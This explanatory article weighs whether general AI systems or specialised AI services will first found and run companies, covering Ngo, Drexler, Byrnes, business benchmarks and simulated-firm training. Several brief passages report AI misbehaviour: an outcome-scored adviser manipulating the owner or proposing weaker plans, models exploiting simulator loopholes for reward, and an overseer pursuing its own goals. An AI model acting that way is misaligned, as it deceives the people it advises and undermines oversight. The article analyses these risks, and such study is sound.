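# Whether general or specialised AI systems will first automate entrepreneurship and firm management

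## What it means for AI to found and run a company

A founder has to pick a product, get it made, find customers and sign contracts. Running the company then involves setting prices, hiring people and deciding how to spend money. AI systems already do parts of this work, and researchers and technology executives disagree about how AI will take over the rest, especially in technology companies. Some expect a single general-purpose system to learn the whole job, roughly as a capable person would. Others expect specialised assistants to take over tasks such as customer support and bookkeeping one at a time, while people stay in charge. Eric Drexler described a version of this second view, which he called "AI services", in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

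Calling an AI system a "specialised assistant" implies both that it is good at only a few things and that a person makes the decisions. Either can be true without the other, so evidence for one does not prove the other.

### Breadth and autonomy

A general-purpose model is trained on broad data, and people use it for many kinds of task without rebuilding it for each. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. A specialised system is trained, tuned or engineered for a single business function. Richard Ngo makes a similar distinction in *AGI safety from first principles*, between systems that developers optimised for a particular task and systems that can learn a new task with little or no training specific to it. Running a company involves many tasks that nobody listed beforehand, so the difference matters more here than in a task like invoice processing.

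Autonomy depends on who makes the decisions. An assistant does work or gives advice, but a person decides. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out its own actions with tools such as a web browser or a payment account. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the AI for help. The user becomes a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5. Other sources use the word "agent" more loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes one that reserves the word for fully autonomous AI, and adds that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

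Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score systems from 0 to 5 on generality and, separately, on autonomy. They give a Waymo self-driving car 4 for autonomy, since it copes with traffic without a driver, and 2 for generality, since driving is all it does. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot of 2022, leans the other way, with 3 for generality and 2 for autonomy, because a person has to start each task and check the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model with access to tools, scores the same 3 for generality but moves up to 3 for autonomy. In business the four combinations look like this:

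| | A person decides | The system decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow competence** | Bookkeeping software suggests an account for each invoice and waits for the bookkeeper to confirm it | A fraud filter blocks card payments in an online shop with nobody watching |
| **Broad competence** | A founder asks a chatbot for a draft contract in the morning and a sales forecast in the afternoon, and uses whatever seems good | An agent gets a bank balance and an instruction to make a profit, then picks the stock, writes to suppliers and sets the prices |

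People who say that AI will run companies usually mean that it will make decisions across the whole business with little human oversight. Fraud filters, which businesses have used for decades, don't meet that description because they automate only one kind of decision.

Researchers disagree about how closely autonomy is tied to general ability. *Defining AI Agents* describes a scale by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind on which greater general ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice, because a developer can make even a very capable agent consult its user before every action. Both can be right, since ability can limit how much autonomy is possible while the developer decides how much of it to allow. Better models will remove the reason for keeping a person in charge of a company if that reason is that the AI makes too many mistakes,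 but not if it is that the owner, the bank or the law requires somebody to be answerable.

The levels also have a complication, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system. A bookkeeping agent that checks every entry with an AI manager has low autonomy on their scale, even though no person takes part.

### Where the specialisation sits

"Specialised" is an ambiguous term because most business agents now run on general-purpose models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Thirteen were platforms for automating business work in areas such as sales, support and personnel. Only the leading AI developers and Chinese companies ran their own models, and most of the agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Nine of the 30 let customers choose among models from different providers,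 which suggests that the business skill does not lie in the model. The index excludes products for a single field, such as legal analysis, so it is good evidence about business platforms but weaker evidence about the narrowest tools.

The seller of a specialised product may add several things to a general-purpose model. For an online shop's support product, the seller may train the model further on old support conversations. It may also build a scaffold, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and instructions (some papers call it a harness), with a fixed procedure for refunds. It may connect the shop's order records and set permissions so that the system can refund $50 but not $500. Only the extra training changes the model. If the seller makes only the other three additions, the product still runs on a general-purpose model, and the seller could widen its job by rewriting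 some instructions and opening some accounts.

HubSpot sells marketing and sales software, and its Breeze agents can fall in either column of the table above, depending on their approval setting. Customers set up the agents by filling in fields in ready-made prompt templates, and OpenAI supplies the models. The agents work mostly on the customer's internal databases, within limits set by tool permissions and user roles. By default a person has to approve their actions, but agents that start automatically when data change can run without approval.

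Staufer and colleagues rate those background agents at level 5, the top of the scale, while *Defining AI Agents* repeats the view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The two statements cover different amounts of work. An agent can update a customer's record unsupervised and still have no say in whether the company should keep selling to that customer. The entry rules for the index show the same gap. Staufer and colleagues required agents to be able to pursue high-level objectives, such as "make money", though in practice they asked for at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. That rule is sensible for a catalogue of products, but an agent could meet it and still be far from able to run a company.

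The case for general systems requires one model that can itself handle product, sales, money and people, including problems that nobody prepared it for. It can have a scaffold, as long as the scaffold mostly supplies access (an inbox, a bank login, somewhere to keep notes) and not a worked-out method for each job. The model must also be autonomous. *Automating supervision of AI delegates* argues that an AI running a company would have to act on its own for long periods, and that the people around it might know very little about what it was doing, so "tool" would be the wrong word for it.

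The case for specialised assistants depends on two claims. The first is that function-specific tuning, private data or engineered procedures let a product, such as one for customer support, outperform the bare model it runs on. The second is that people keep making the decisions that connect one function to the next. One claim could hold without the other. Specialised agents might pass work to one another with no person in between, in which case only the first claim would hold. Or companies might use one general model for every function but supervise it closely, and then each side would be half right, one about the model and the other about human control.

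### Founding, running and deciding

Founding a company means choosing a business idea, building the first product and winning the first customers. Running one means managing an existing business, including its prices, spending, staff and strategy. The difference matters for AI because failure does less damage when founding a company than when running one. Software can launch a thousand small apps at little cost, and only one has to catch on. An established company already has customers, employees and debts, and a single bad decision can undo years of good ones. An AI system could therefore be a useful founder but make too many mistakes to manage an established company, or it could keep an existing business going without ever having an idea worth funding.

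A company's headcount does not determine whether AI runs it. One person with a dozen AI tools may bring in revenue that once took a staff of fifty, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has predicted a one-person company worth a billion dollars. If that person still picks the product, sets the budget and decides when to give up, a human runs the company. An AI system that sets the budget and tells people what to work on is running the firm, even if the firm has hundreds of employees.

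Signatures can also be a misleading sign of who makes the decisions. An owner who approves everything an agent proposes without reading it is only formally deciding. Better evidence is how often the owner rejects or changes a proposal, and whether the owner knows enough about the business to do so.

### Tests and thresholds

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), he wrote that language models had all but passed Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and he wanted to measure what an AI can get done instead. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and logistics firms, negotiate contracts and run the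 marketing. A person would still approve various steps, open the bank account and sign. Suleyman called such a system "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between the chatbots of 2023 and human-level AI, and thought it might be only two years away. He thought the missing pieces were a reliable memory and the ability to combine many goals and subgoals into one plan.

The test requires broad competence and substantial but not full autonomy, and it mostly tests founding. A few months is too short to show whether the AI can keep a business healthy, and the AI may have no employees to manage. The wording also doesn't specify whether the $1 million is profit or sales. A $1 million profit would be a tenfold return in a matter of months, which few human traders ever manage. Sales of $1 million are much easier to reach. A shop that sells everything at cost and spends the takings on new stock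 would get there after ten rounds without making any profit.

Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead Long Live the Turing Test* (2023) raises two other objections: most people would fail the test, and a spreadsheet script that followed mutual funds could probably pass it, given enough time. The spreadsheet objection is weak, because money growing at 7 per cent a year takes about 34 years to increase tenfold, and Suleyman allows a few months in retail. The objection about people is stronger. Suleyman can answer that the test does not try to measure intelligence as such, but if most capable people would fail, a single success by an AI may be luck, so anyone who reports a pass should also report the number of attempts.

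*How to test for artificial general intelligence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a more modest test, the "Turing-AGI Test". A computer gets the same access as a remote worker and passes if it does a work task as well as a skilled person. This tests breadth well enough, but someone else chooses the task, and choosing what to work on is a large part of what a founder does.

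In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a far more demanding test while interviewing Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the board. Fridman suggested defining it as a system that could do Huang's own job by starting, growing and running a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Such a system would have to innovate, find customers, sell to them and build a team of "some agents, some humans". Fridman asked whether this was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. Huang answered "I think it's now" and "I think we've achieved AGI", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*.

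The explanation that followed was a good deal smaller than the headline. Fridman had asked for a billion, Huang pointed out, and "you didn't say forever". An agent might create some little app that a few billion people used for 50 cents each, and the business might fold shortly afterwards, as many did in the early internet years. (The transcript calls the agent "Open-Claude". In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jensen Huang Says AGI is Here, and It Can Run Companies Too!* it is OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform.)

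Huang called this "possible" but named no company that had done it. Two billion payments of 50 cents come to $1 billion, but that is revenue, and Fridman had asked what the company would be worth. A buyer would be unlikely to pay $1 billion for an app whose users were about to leave. Success could also come from luck. Huang described people in China already setting their agents to earn money; if one launch in 10,000 caught on, 100,000 agents would produce about ten hits even if none of them were good at business.

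Fridman's threshold would also miss a great deal of entrepreneurship and management. Almost no human founder meets it. An AI that competently managed ten thousand corner shops, each with its own owner, would fail it despite having automated an enormous amount of management.

Huang's answer could still be true, because so much depends on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check a comparable claim against five families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under the performance-based definitions. Under the economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI had replaced labour. Aguilera Briones also wants people to ask who gains from a given threshold, which is a fair question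 about Huang's answer because he sells the chips.

Huang's claim in the interview that AGI has arrived rests on a company that an agent could found and then lose within months. His remark about NVIDIA, which he has run for more than thirty years, is more useful for understanding company management: "The odds of 100,000 of those agents building NVIDIA," he said, "is zero percent."

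## The case that general ability comes first

Running a company like Nvidia is hard to practise because nobody can repeat the same thirty years. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, expected general systems to run companies before anyone could train an AI directly for the job. He argued that there are too few chief executives to supply the training data, and that their work involves too much of the world to simulate.

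### Ngo's argument

Ngo calls direct training on a single task the task-based approach. Developers used it for the programs that mastered Go and StarCraft. In the generalisation-based approach, they train a system on other tasks with plenty of data, and it applies what it learned to the new task, which AI researchers call transfer. Ngo's example was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that learned to predict the next word of a text and then did well on other language tasks without training on them specifically. Chief executives similarly use skills they learned as children, though almost nothing they learned then was about running a company.

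For companies, the argument goes as follows:

1. Direct training works where developers can collect or generate a great deal of data.
2. A chief executive sets strategy, hires people and writes speeches. Doing any of this well depends on the industry, the company's size and culture, its competitors, its relations with governments, and how all of these will change over decades.
3. Nobody can simulate that much of the world well enough to produce training data in bulk, as developers do for games.
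4. Real chief executives are few. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and gets rewards for good results, often takes billions of steps even on much simpler tasks.
5. Training on data-rich tasks can give a system planning and learning skills that adapt quickly to the job, so general systems will do it well first.

Ngo thought direct training might produce an AI chief executive with an enormous research effort and help from specialised AI systems, but he expected general systems to be able to do the job long before then.

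The argument still allows specialised AI a large role. Ngo was confident that direct training would be first to produce superhuman self-driving cars, and thought it might automate most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics, given the right data. Much of a company's work resembles those tasks more than it resembles the chief executive's job. There are thousands of similar invoices, support requests and standard contracts to train on, often with a record of how each one ended. Specialised systems could therefore take over most of a company's work, and Ngo could still be right that a general system will be first to do the chief executive's job.

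Ngo later explained the link between scarce data and generality to Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. A system can rely on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow field, but it needs something better if it has to act over long periods, cope with many environments or learn from little data. Running a company involves all three. Ngo also gave an engineering reason to expect one system to be more efficient than many. When developers train a whole network on one feedback signal, its parts adapt to one another, whereas pricing and hiring tools from different sellers have not been trained together to make a profit.

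### How short the data are

Some invented figures illustrate the shortage. Suppose 100,000 firms have chief executives who each make 50 major decisions a year for 20 years. That makes 100 million decisions, and a training run of one billion steps would use ten times as many. Most of the decisions would also be useless for training. Many would be made in conversations that nobody wrote down, and the effect of an acquisition is hard to separate from the effects of interest rates, a rival's troubles and the other 49 decisions that year. If one decision in a hundred came with a usable record of what the executive knew and what followed, a million would remain.

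The comparison is rough because a step in a game may be one small move, and an agent could learn much more from a well-documented acquisition. The systems that took billions of steps also started with no knowledge, and no one builds business agents that way anymore.

Real company records have come up for sale. In August, Bomey (2026) reported in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* that Google had won a bankruptcy auction for the airline's internal data with an offer of $10 million, though a judge still had to approve the deal. The archive holds about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, and Google said the data could help improve its AI models. At less than two cents a message, price is hardly an obstacle, but finding sellers may be. Healthy companies have little reason to part with such records, so the supply will come disproportionately from companies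 that failed.

*MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that company archives are often fragmentary, with no full account of what each person knew at the time. An archive also contains only the decisions people made. Reinforcement learning depends on trying the alternatives, but the Spirit emails can't show what would have happened if the airline had kept a route it dropped.

A model trained to copy recorded actions may still run a business badly. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, trained a model from the open Qwen family on 65,235 actions from 44 profitable runs of a simulated wholesale business. It became much better at predicting the recorded actions. But when they put it in charge for the last 30 days of a quarter, it broke down in 17 of 24 attempts and never beat the original run. Most of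 the failures were technical, such as malformed commands, so the trial is weak evidence about business judgement. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the model failed to learn because the records left out the reasoning behind each action. Company emails often leave out that reasoning too.

### Training in simulated firms

Ngo thought it nearly impossible to simulate a chief executive's world in enough detail to train a model on. Researchers have since built many simulated businesses, but they use most of them for testing. *CEO-Bench* (2026) puts a model in charge of a startup for 500 simulated days, and *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests models on planning changes to a company, leaves training to future work. Two teams, however, have trained models inside simulated firms.

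In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small general-purpose model, to run an online clothing shop. They had it run the shop 1,080 times, for 7 to 15 simulated days each time, and rewarded the better runs. They then tested it on eleven longer scenarios outside the training set, including a supplier's failure and a sudden crash in demand. Training raised its average score from 0.136 to 0.373 out of 1, and the share of runs that ended in profit from 3 to 72 per cent. It still scored below a scripted checklist in all eleven scenarios.

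The trained model improved mostly at carrying out routine tasks reliably. It shipped more orders on time and dealt with more returns, but it did little repricing or restocking and placed fewer purchase orders than before. An owner would want more than good clerical work from a manager. The test was also fairly easy, because every scenario used the same shop, catalogue and hidden market.

Bansal and colleagues held out an entire firm for testing. Their simulator has a model do the buying for a fresh-produce wholesaler for 90 days. Shortages hurt later sales, because a restaurant that receives too little orders less for weeks. For each exercise, they replayed a stronger model's run up to a morning late in the quarter, then had Qwen3.8-27B finish the quarter four times from that point. An attempt earned a reward only if it ended with more profit than the original run.

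On the unseen firm, the trained and untrained versions received the same instructions. The trained version was steadier. It withdrew its protection for customers facing short deliveries about once a quarter, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained version, and it lost more than $10,000 in one quarter out of twelve, compared with three for the untrained version. It did $1,489 a quarter better, but with a standard error of $1,133 the true gain could be zero. It still lost $4,495 a quarter, while GPT-6 Astra, a leading general-purpose model without this training, made $1,969.

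One of its failures illustrates what Ngo meant by context. On the firm that Bansal and colleagues used for development, the trained model moved its orders elsewhere when a supplier became unreliable, because another supplier could deliver the next day. On the unseen firm, the reliable alternatives took two days, and the model gave the failing supplier 74.6 per cent of its orders, up from 66.8, although its notes recorded the cancellations. The extra day, perhaps combined with an instruction to keep stocks low, was enough to stop the model from doing what had worked before. This happened even though both firms were in the same trade and had been designed by the same people.

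Direct training in a simulator is therefore feasible for a buying desk and for parts of running a web shop. Neither simulator requires the model to hire anyone, enter a new industry or deal with a government, so Ngo's premise about the chief executive's job still stands.

Zeng and colleagues want to simulate more of the company. In their simulator, AI agents in standing roles discuss and make the firm's decisions, while customers, suppliers and competitors respond. They can save any moment and replay it with a different decision, which provides the alternatives that an archive lacks. The danger is that agents learn quirks of the simulation that don't hold in real markets, which they call simulator overfitting. They took some of their economic rules from Capitalism II, a commercial computer game, and checked the combined market against patterns from studies of real ones. This check is sensible,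 but it can only cover effects that somebody has already measured.

More realism also makes results harder to judge. *Business Arena* (2026) describes this as the central tension in business simulation, because real markets have hidden conditions and no single correct course of action. Training makes the problem worse, since a model trained for reward will find and exploit the designers' mistakes. Raghuvanshi and colleagues had to close many loopholes in their simulated clothing shop, and wrote a scripted "exploiter" to confirm that none of them still worked. This was practical because the shop has few rules, but a simulated world with governments, investors and office politics would have far more loopholes.

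### Whether learning from text counts as transfer

These experiments used very little training by the standards Ngo cited. Raghuvanshi and colleagues capped each run at 150 turns, so their 1,080 runs total at most 162,000 turns, and Bansal and colleagues used only 64 attempts. So little training can work because the models had already trained on an enormous amount of text and didn't have to learn what a refund or a supplier is. Ngo's billions of steps therefore overstate what direct training needs today, but the reduction comes from transfer, which is the part of the argument he was defending.

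This counts as transfer in Ngo's usage, even though language models learn from text that includes business memoirs, case studies and letters to shareholders, which could be seen as direct training in management. His example was GPT-2, and predicting the next word of a memoir is a different task from running the company in it. He also treated the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, because people can divide up tasks however they like.

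A model that mainly repeats what managers have written should perform worse the more a business differs from anything in print, while one that has learned to plan and weigh evidence in general should be less affected. A simulated firm with invented products and unfamiliar rules could show which kind a model is, and would be a better test than another clothing shop.

Training on business tasks can also improve general ability. In *AgentMercury*, Jeong (2026) generated 4,783 practice environments from business scenarios in 14 industries and used them to train small models by reinforcement learning. One model improved from 12.3 to 15.7 on a test of business workflows and from 45.9 to 56.0 on a mathematics competition unrelated to the training. The two scales aren't comparable, but the training evidently improved more than business skills. If developers train a model on thousands of varied companies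 to build an AI manager, they may end up with a better general model, and it would be hard to say whether the general or the specialised approach had succeeded first.

### Byrnes's argument from novelty

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, gave a different reason in 2026 for expecting general ability to be necessary. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have told him how to run a modern cloud computing company, because there was no such thing until he and his employees invented it. In Byrnes's view, an AI that could do every task Bezos has ever done would still not replace him, because his value lay in working out what to do next when nobody already knew.

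More data would not answer this objection. If every company recorded every decision, the data shortage Ngo describes would ease, but the records would still cover only businesses that already exist. Byrnes points to the human brain as evidence that this limit can be overcome. The brain has barely changed since people lived on the African savannah, yet people built the modern economy without needing a redesigned brain for each new industry.

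Steven Byrnes thinks humans will always be better than language models at founding and running companies. He told Liron, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, that language models draw their power mostly from imitation. In situations like those in their training data, they do what people usefully did next, so they struggle more the further they get from anything people have done or written down. He thinks both humans and language models will be beaten by another kind of AI that learns by reinforcement and planning, as he believes the brain does. Thousands of copies of it could work in different companies and pool what they learned.

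Ngo and Byrnes therefore agree that general ability comes first but disagree about how it will be achieved. Ngo told Filan that scaling up neural networks might achieve it without a big change of paradigm. If Byrnes is right, today's models could improve for years without ever producing the AI founder people expect.

Mathematics partly tests the claim about imitation. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) divides such results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, and Byrnes could accept both as recombination. Still, the model found a result that people had missed for 80 years. Developers can train models heavily on mathematics because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can often check it, whereas it may take years to learn whether a new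 kind of company was a good idea. Byrnes also admitted to Liron that the abilities of current models would probably have surprised him, which is a reason to be careful with his "never".

The stronger evidence for Byrnes concerns learning on the job. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has 18 models run online shops for a simulated year. The models placed 8,647 repeat orders for items from honest suppliers, yet 16 of the 18 showed no clear sign of bargaining the price down over the year. Some may have had a decent price from the start. Even so, an employer would worry about a human buyer who had learned nothing from a year of haggling with one supplier. The result also counts against Ngo, at least for current models, because his general system has to adapt quickly to a company it has never seen.

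Byrnes's argument is weaker for ordinary businesses. The owner of a fourth dental practice or a franchised sandwich shop doesn't need to invent something like cloud computing, and the franchisee gets a manual. Many startups copy an idea that has already worked in another country. The best human is also a very high standard for management. Large companies make most of their decisions through layers of managers who have partial information and careers to protect. An AI with mediocre judgement that read every report and had no career to protect might do better than that hierarchy long before it could match Bezos.

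### What would refute the argument

Ngo's claim is about which kind of system comes first, so the clearest refutation would be a specialised system that ran unfamiliar real firms well for several years before general models could do so without direct training in running companies. The specialised system would have to owe its skill mainly to such training, and success in the simulator where it trained would not be enough.

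Nearly every candidate system will start from a general-purpose model, so researchers would need to separate the effect of general ability from that of business training. They could give a weak model and a strong one the same business training, then compare the trained and untrained versions of both on new firms. If the trained weak model beat the untrained strong one, the training would have contributed more than the strong model's extra general ability.

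Bansal and colleagues come closest to making this comparison, and their results favour Ngo's view. In runs that began on day 60, switching to a newer version of Qwen was worth $2,944, give or take $1,038. Direct training was worth about half as much over a full quarter, and the true gain might be zero. The tests differed, so the ratio means little. Their trained model finished ahead of 8 of the 16 general models on the unseen firm, including Grok 4.7, but direct training may not be the reason. The model also had extra instructions containing rules from the training firms, and with those instructions even the untrained version lost less than Grok.

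The shortage of data may not last, either. If a million AI-run web shops each made 50 major decisions a year, they would log 50 million annually, half of the 20-year total in the earlier illustration. The software could record the information available for each decision and try different prices in otherwise similar shops, which no archive of human decisions allows. Directly trained systems might then catch up in small retail, while Ngo could still be right about companies like Nvidia, which are too few to produce that much data.

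## The case that specialised services come first

A company could automate most of its work without an AI chief executive. It could buy market research, code and customer support separately, each from a system that does nothing else. The shortage of data on chief executives that Ngo describes would then matter much less, because nobody would have to train one system for the whole job. Drexler made the fullest case for this route, which he called Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

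### Drexler's model

An AI service, in Drexler's sense, delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. Translation is his main example. The system takes in a text, returns it in another language and stops. It may need a good deal of knowledge about chemistry or history to translate well, but it applies it only to the translation.

The services are comprehensive if together they can do everything a general AI could do, including developing new services. No single system then needs general competence or long-term goals. Drexler compares this with human organisations, which do things that none of their members could do alone. A chemical company needs chemists, engineers and accountants, who can all train at the same time because they need little of one another's knowledge.

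Drexler expected services to come first because of how people develop and buy technology. Customers pay for results on particular tasks, and no task requires every possible skill. Developers can therefore sell a system for one task long before they can build one for all of them. AI research also consists of tasks, such as designing and testing networks, and each one that developers automate makes the next service cheaper to build. By the time anyone could build a general agent, the same technology could already have supplied the services people wanted from it. Drexler therefore saw little practical reason to build the agent, but he thought people would probably do so unless somebody stopped them, because so many want to.

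Requests also have to reach the right service. Drexler pictures the possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks are close together and each service covers a region. Software could represent each request as a list of numbers and find the nearest service, much as online shops match searches to products. If no service came close, the request would go to a slower and more expensive service that builds new ones. This could work well for a company that knows what to ask for, but much of founding a company is working out what to ask for.

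Drexler divides management into separate tasks in the same way. His main example is medical research, where he expected AI to take over project management and funding decisions bit by bit, along with the technical work. He found it hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as one task for a generic system to learn. He also argued that the knowledge needed to manage a chemical plant has only limited overlap with what its specialists know, so coordination can be another specialised service.

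Planning can be split among several specialised services. In Eric Drexler's sketch of an engineering design system, one component discusses the client's wishes, another turns them into a specification, and others generate, simulate and score designs. The resulting design then competes with rival designs before anyone builds it. No component needs a goal that extends beyond its own step.

Drexler expected senior people to keep their authority over strategy, because strategic decisions usually allow time for thought, unlike those in missile defence and high-frequency trading, which are too fast for humans. A system that could make an excellent decision could instead give people excellent options to choose from.

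Whether the options are honest depends on how developers score the adviser. Suppose one plan would earn a company $100,000 and the owner is 50 per cent likely to accept it, while a weaker plan would earn $70,000 and the owner is 90 per cent likely to accept it. An adviser scored on what the company actually earns will propose the weaker plan, because its expected earnings are $63,000 (0.9 × $70,000), compared with $50,000 (0.5 × $100,000) for the better plan. It will also score higher if it manipulates the owner. Drexler proposes scoring the advice on what would happen if the owner followed it. The better plan then scores higher, and persuasion adds nothing. He admits that competition may still favour advisers that tell clients what they like to hear.

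### A product launch in six services

Imagine that someone wants to launch a web app that helps small landlords keep track of repairs. Drexler's model would divide the work roughly like this:

| Service | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Market research | A question about what landlords would pay for, $2,000 and a week | Interview summaries, rivals' prices and an estimate of demand |
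| Design | The research and a list of features | Drawings of each screen and a specification |
| Coding | The specification and a set of tests | An app that passes the tests |
| Pricing | Estimated demand, running costs and a target, such as profit or growth | Three price plans with expected sales |
| Advertising | The price, a description of the customer and $5,000 | Adverts and the cost of winning each customer |
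| Support | A customer's question, the manual and the refund rules | An answer, a refund or a handover to a person |

Developers could automate any of these rows without the others. Even if they automated them all, someone would still have to decide whether to build this app or a different one, whether to favour profit or growth, how to divide the money between code and adverts, how many faults to tolerate at launch, and when to give up. A budgeting service could propose three ways to divide the money, but the owner would have to choose one.

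Dividing work between services also causes trouble, because one service can do its job and still leave the company worse off. Say that customers pay $10 a month and stay for ten months, so each brings in $100 and costs $60 in advertising. The pricing service raises the price to $15, and customers now stay for eight months and bring in $120. But fewer of the people who click on an advert sign up, so the cost of winning each customer rises to $90. Revenue per customer has gone up by $20, but what remains after advertising has fallen from $40 to $30.

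A task that nobody has thought of is even harder to assign. Three months after the launch, a third of the support questions may be coming from letting agents who manage hundreds of flats. The support service answers them correctly, the coding service has no fault to fix, and the advertising service reports cheap sign-ups. The company may have found a much better market by accident, and a founder who read the support inbox would probably notice. A monitoring service could read everything each week and list the surprises, but it would have to understand the whole business to tell which ones were opportunities.

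### Who combines the services

Ngo objected to Drexler that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. The landlord app illustrates the second problem. Its owner could give the pricing service the advertising figures, but it would soon need the support costs and the list of planned features too. With enough of these additions, it would become a general manager. If the owner kept it narrow, a rival with one system that used all the figures could set better prices.

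Ngo's safety concern was that developers might train an overseer to combine services for any task. If the overseer had its own goals, it could use every service to pursue them.

He also anticipated the reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services, and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, confirmed that he would make this argument. In the landlord company, one service could break the launch into tasks, another could choose suppliers, and a third could compare spending with the budget, without any of them trying to make the company succeed over ten years. Shah added that a service can have a broad understanding of the world, as a translation system may. The monitoring service could therefore draw on knowledge of the whole business and still only produce a weekly list.

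Ngo and Shah agreed that the dispute depends on how well such work can be broken into parts. Shah's reply shows that a company could divide its management this way, but not that it would keep up with its rivals. Human firms already split management among budget committees, auditors and planning departments, yet nearly all still put one person in charge. That may be because somebody has to see the whole business, or only because owners want one person to hold accountable.

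The two sides are closer on timing. Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system was superhuman at nearly everything. But being superhuman at nearly everything is a much higher standard than being able to run a company, so he could accept this idea and still expect a general system to be the first to do a chief executive's job.

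### BCG's AI-only firm

*Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals* (Lukic, Kataeva and colleagues, 2025), written for the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), describes a company with no human employees. Highly specialised agents work in departments such as marketing and operations. Each department has a lead agent, which assigns tasks and adds or removes agents as needed, and an AI chief executive sets the overall strategy. Human founders would still define the mission and take legal responsibility for the firm.

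No such firm existed when they wrote, and they did not know whether one was five or fifteen years away. They counted more than 100 start-ups founded since 2022 that reported "autonomous capabilities". Roughly half offered to replace particular roles, while more than a tenth aimed to replace entire teams or departments. This fits Drexler's order, at least for what start-ups thought they could sell in 2025.

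The job of a department's lead agent could be a bounded service. Call centres already use software to forecast calls and schedule staff, and assigning support questions to AI agents is a similar problem. But the AI chief executive has to weigh products, money and markets against one another for as long as the firm exists, which takes both broad competence and autonomy. BCG's firm therefore needs a general system at the top, even with specialists below it.

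An owner could test this by replacing the AI chief executive with separate services for budgeting, planning and review. If the firm did just as well, "chief executive" was only a convenient name for several bounded jobs. If it did worse, Ngo was right about what is lost by dividing the job.

Lukic and colleagues expect the chief executive's decisions in such a firm to take effect at once, "with perfect alignment and zero resistance", although they list disagreements between agents among the problems that developers still have to solve. They cite studies of AI-only teams in which the most productive designs were those that emphasised specialisation and coordination. A large experiment at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave more mixed results.

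### When dividing the work helps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams across 260 configurations. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Most of the models worked alone and in four kinds of team on every set:

- In an independent team, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers together.
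- In a centralised team, an orchestrator handed out the work and checked the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debated as equals.
- A hybrid team had an orchestrator but also let the agents talk to one another.

Every arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget, so a team couldn't do better just by having more of either. The table gives the average success rate of single agents and the relative change from the worst kind of team to the best.

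| Tasks | Single agent (per cent) | Change with a team (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +57 to +81 |
| Web research | 31.8 | −35 to +9 |
| Command-line work | 34.4 | −19 to +2 |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2 | −15 to −2 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | −70 to −39 |
| Common office tasks | 62.9 | −11 to +6 |

Teams of agents did well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent could study news and regulation while others read company filings and assessed operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings. Teams did badly at Minecraft, where the work does not divide so easily. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team split these steps among three agents, although only the one crafting the wall had anything useful to do. Across all the tasks, teams did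 0.3 per cent worse on average than single agents.

Agents can divide market research for the landlord app, as they can the financial analysis, with some studying rivals while others interview customers. Repairing the app is harder to divide because each change depends on the one before. The launch as a whole is also partly sequential, because design has to follow research and coding has to follow design. Hiring six services may therefore save less time than an owner hopes.

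Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. If that is right, better models will steadily weaken the case for dividing work. Kim and colleagues call this threshold their most robust finding, and it correctly predicted 15 of 16 results on the software and command-line tasks. But decentralised teams still gained 6 per cent on office tasks, where single agents were already well above the threshold.

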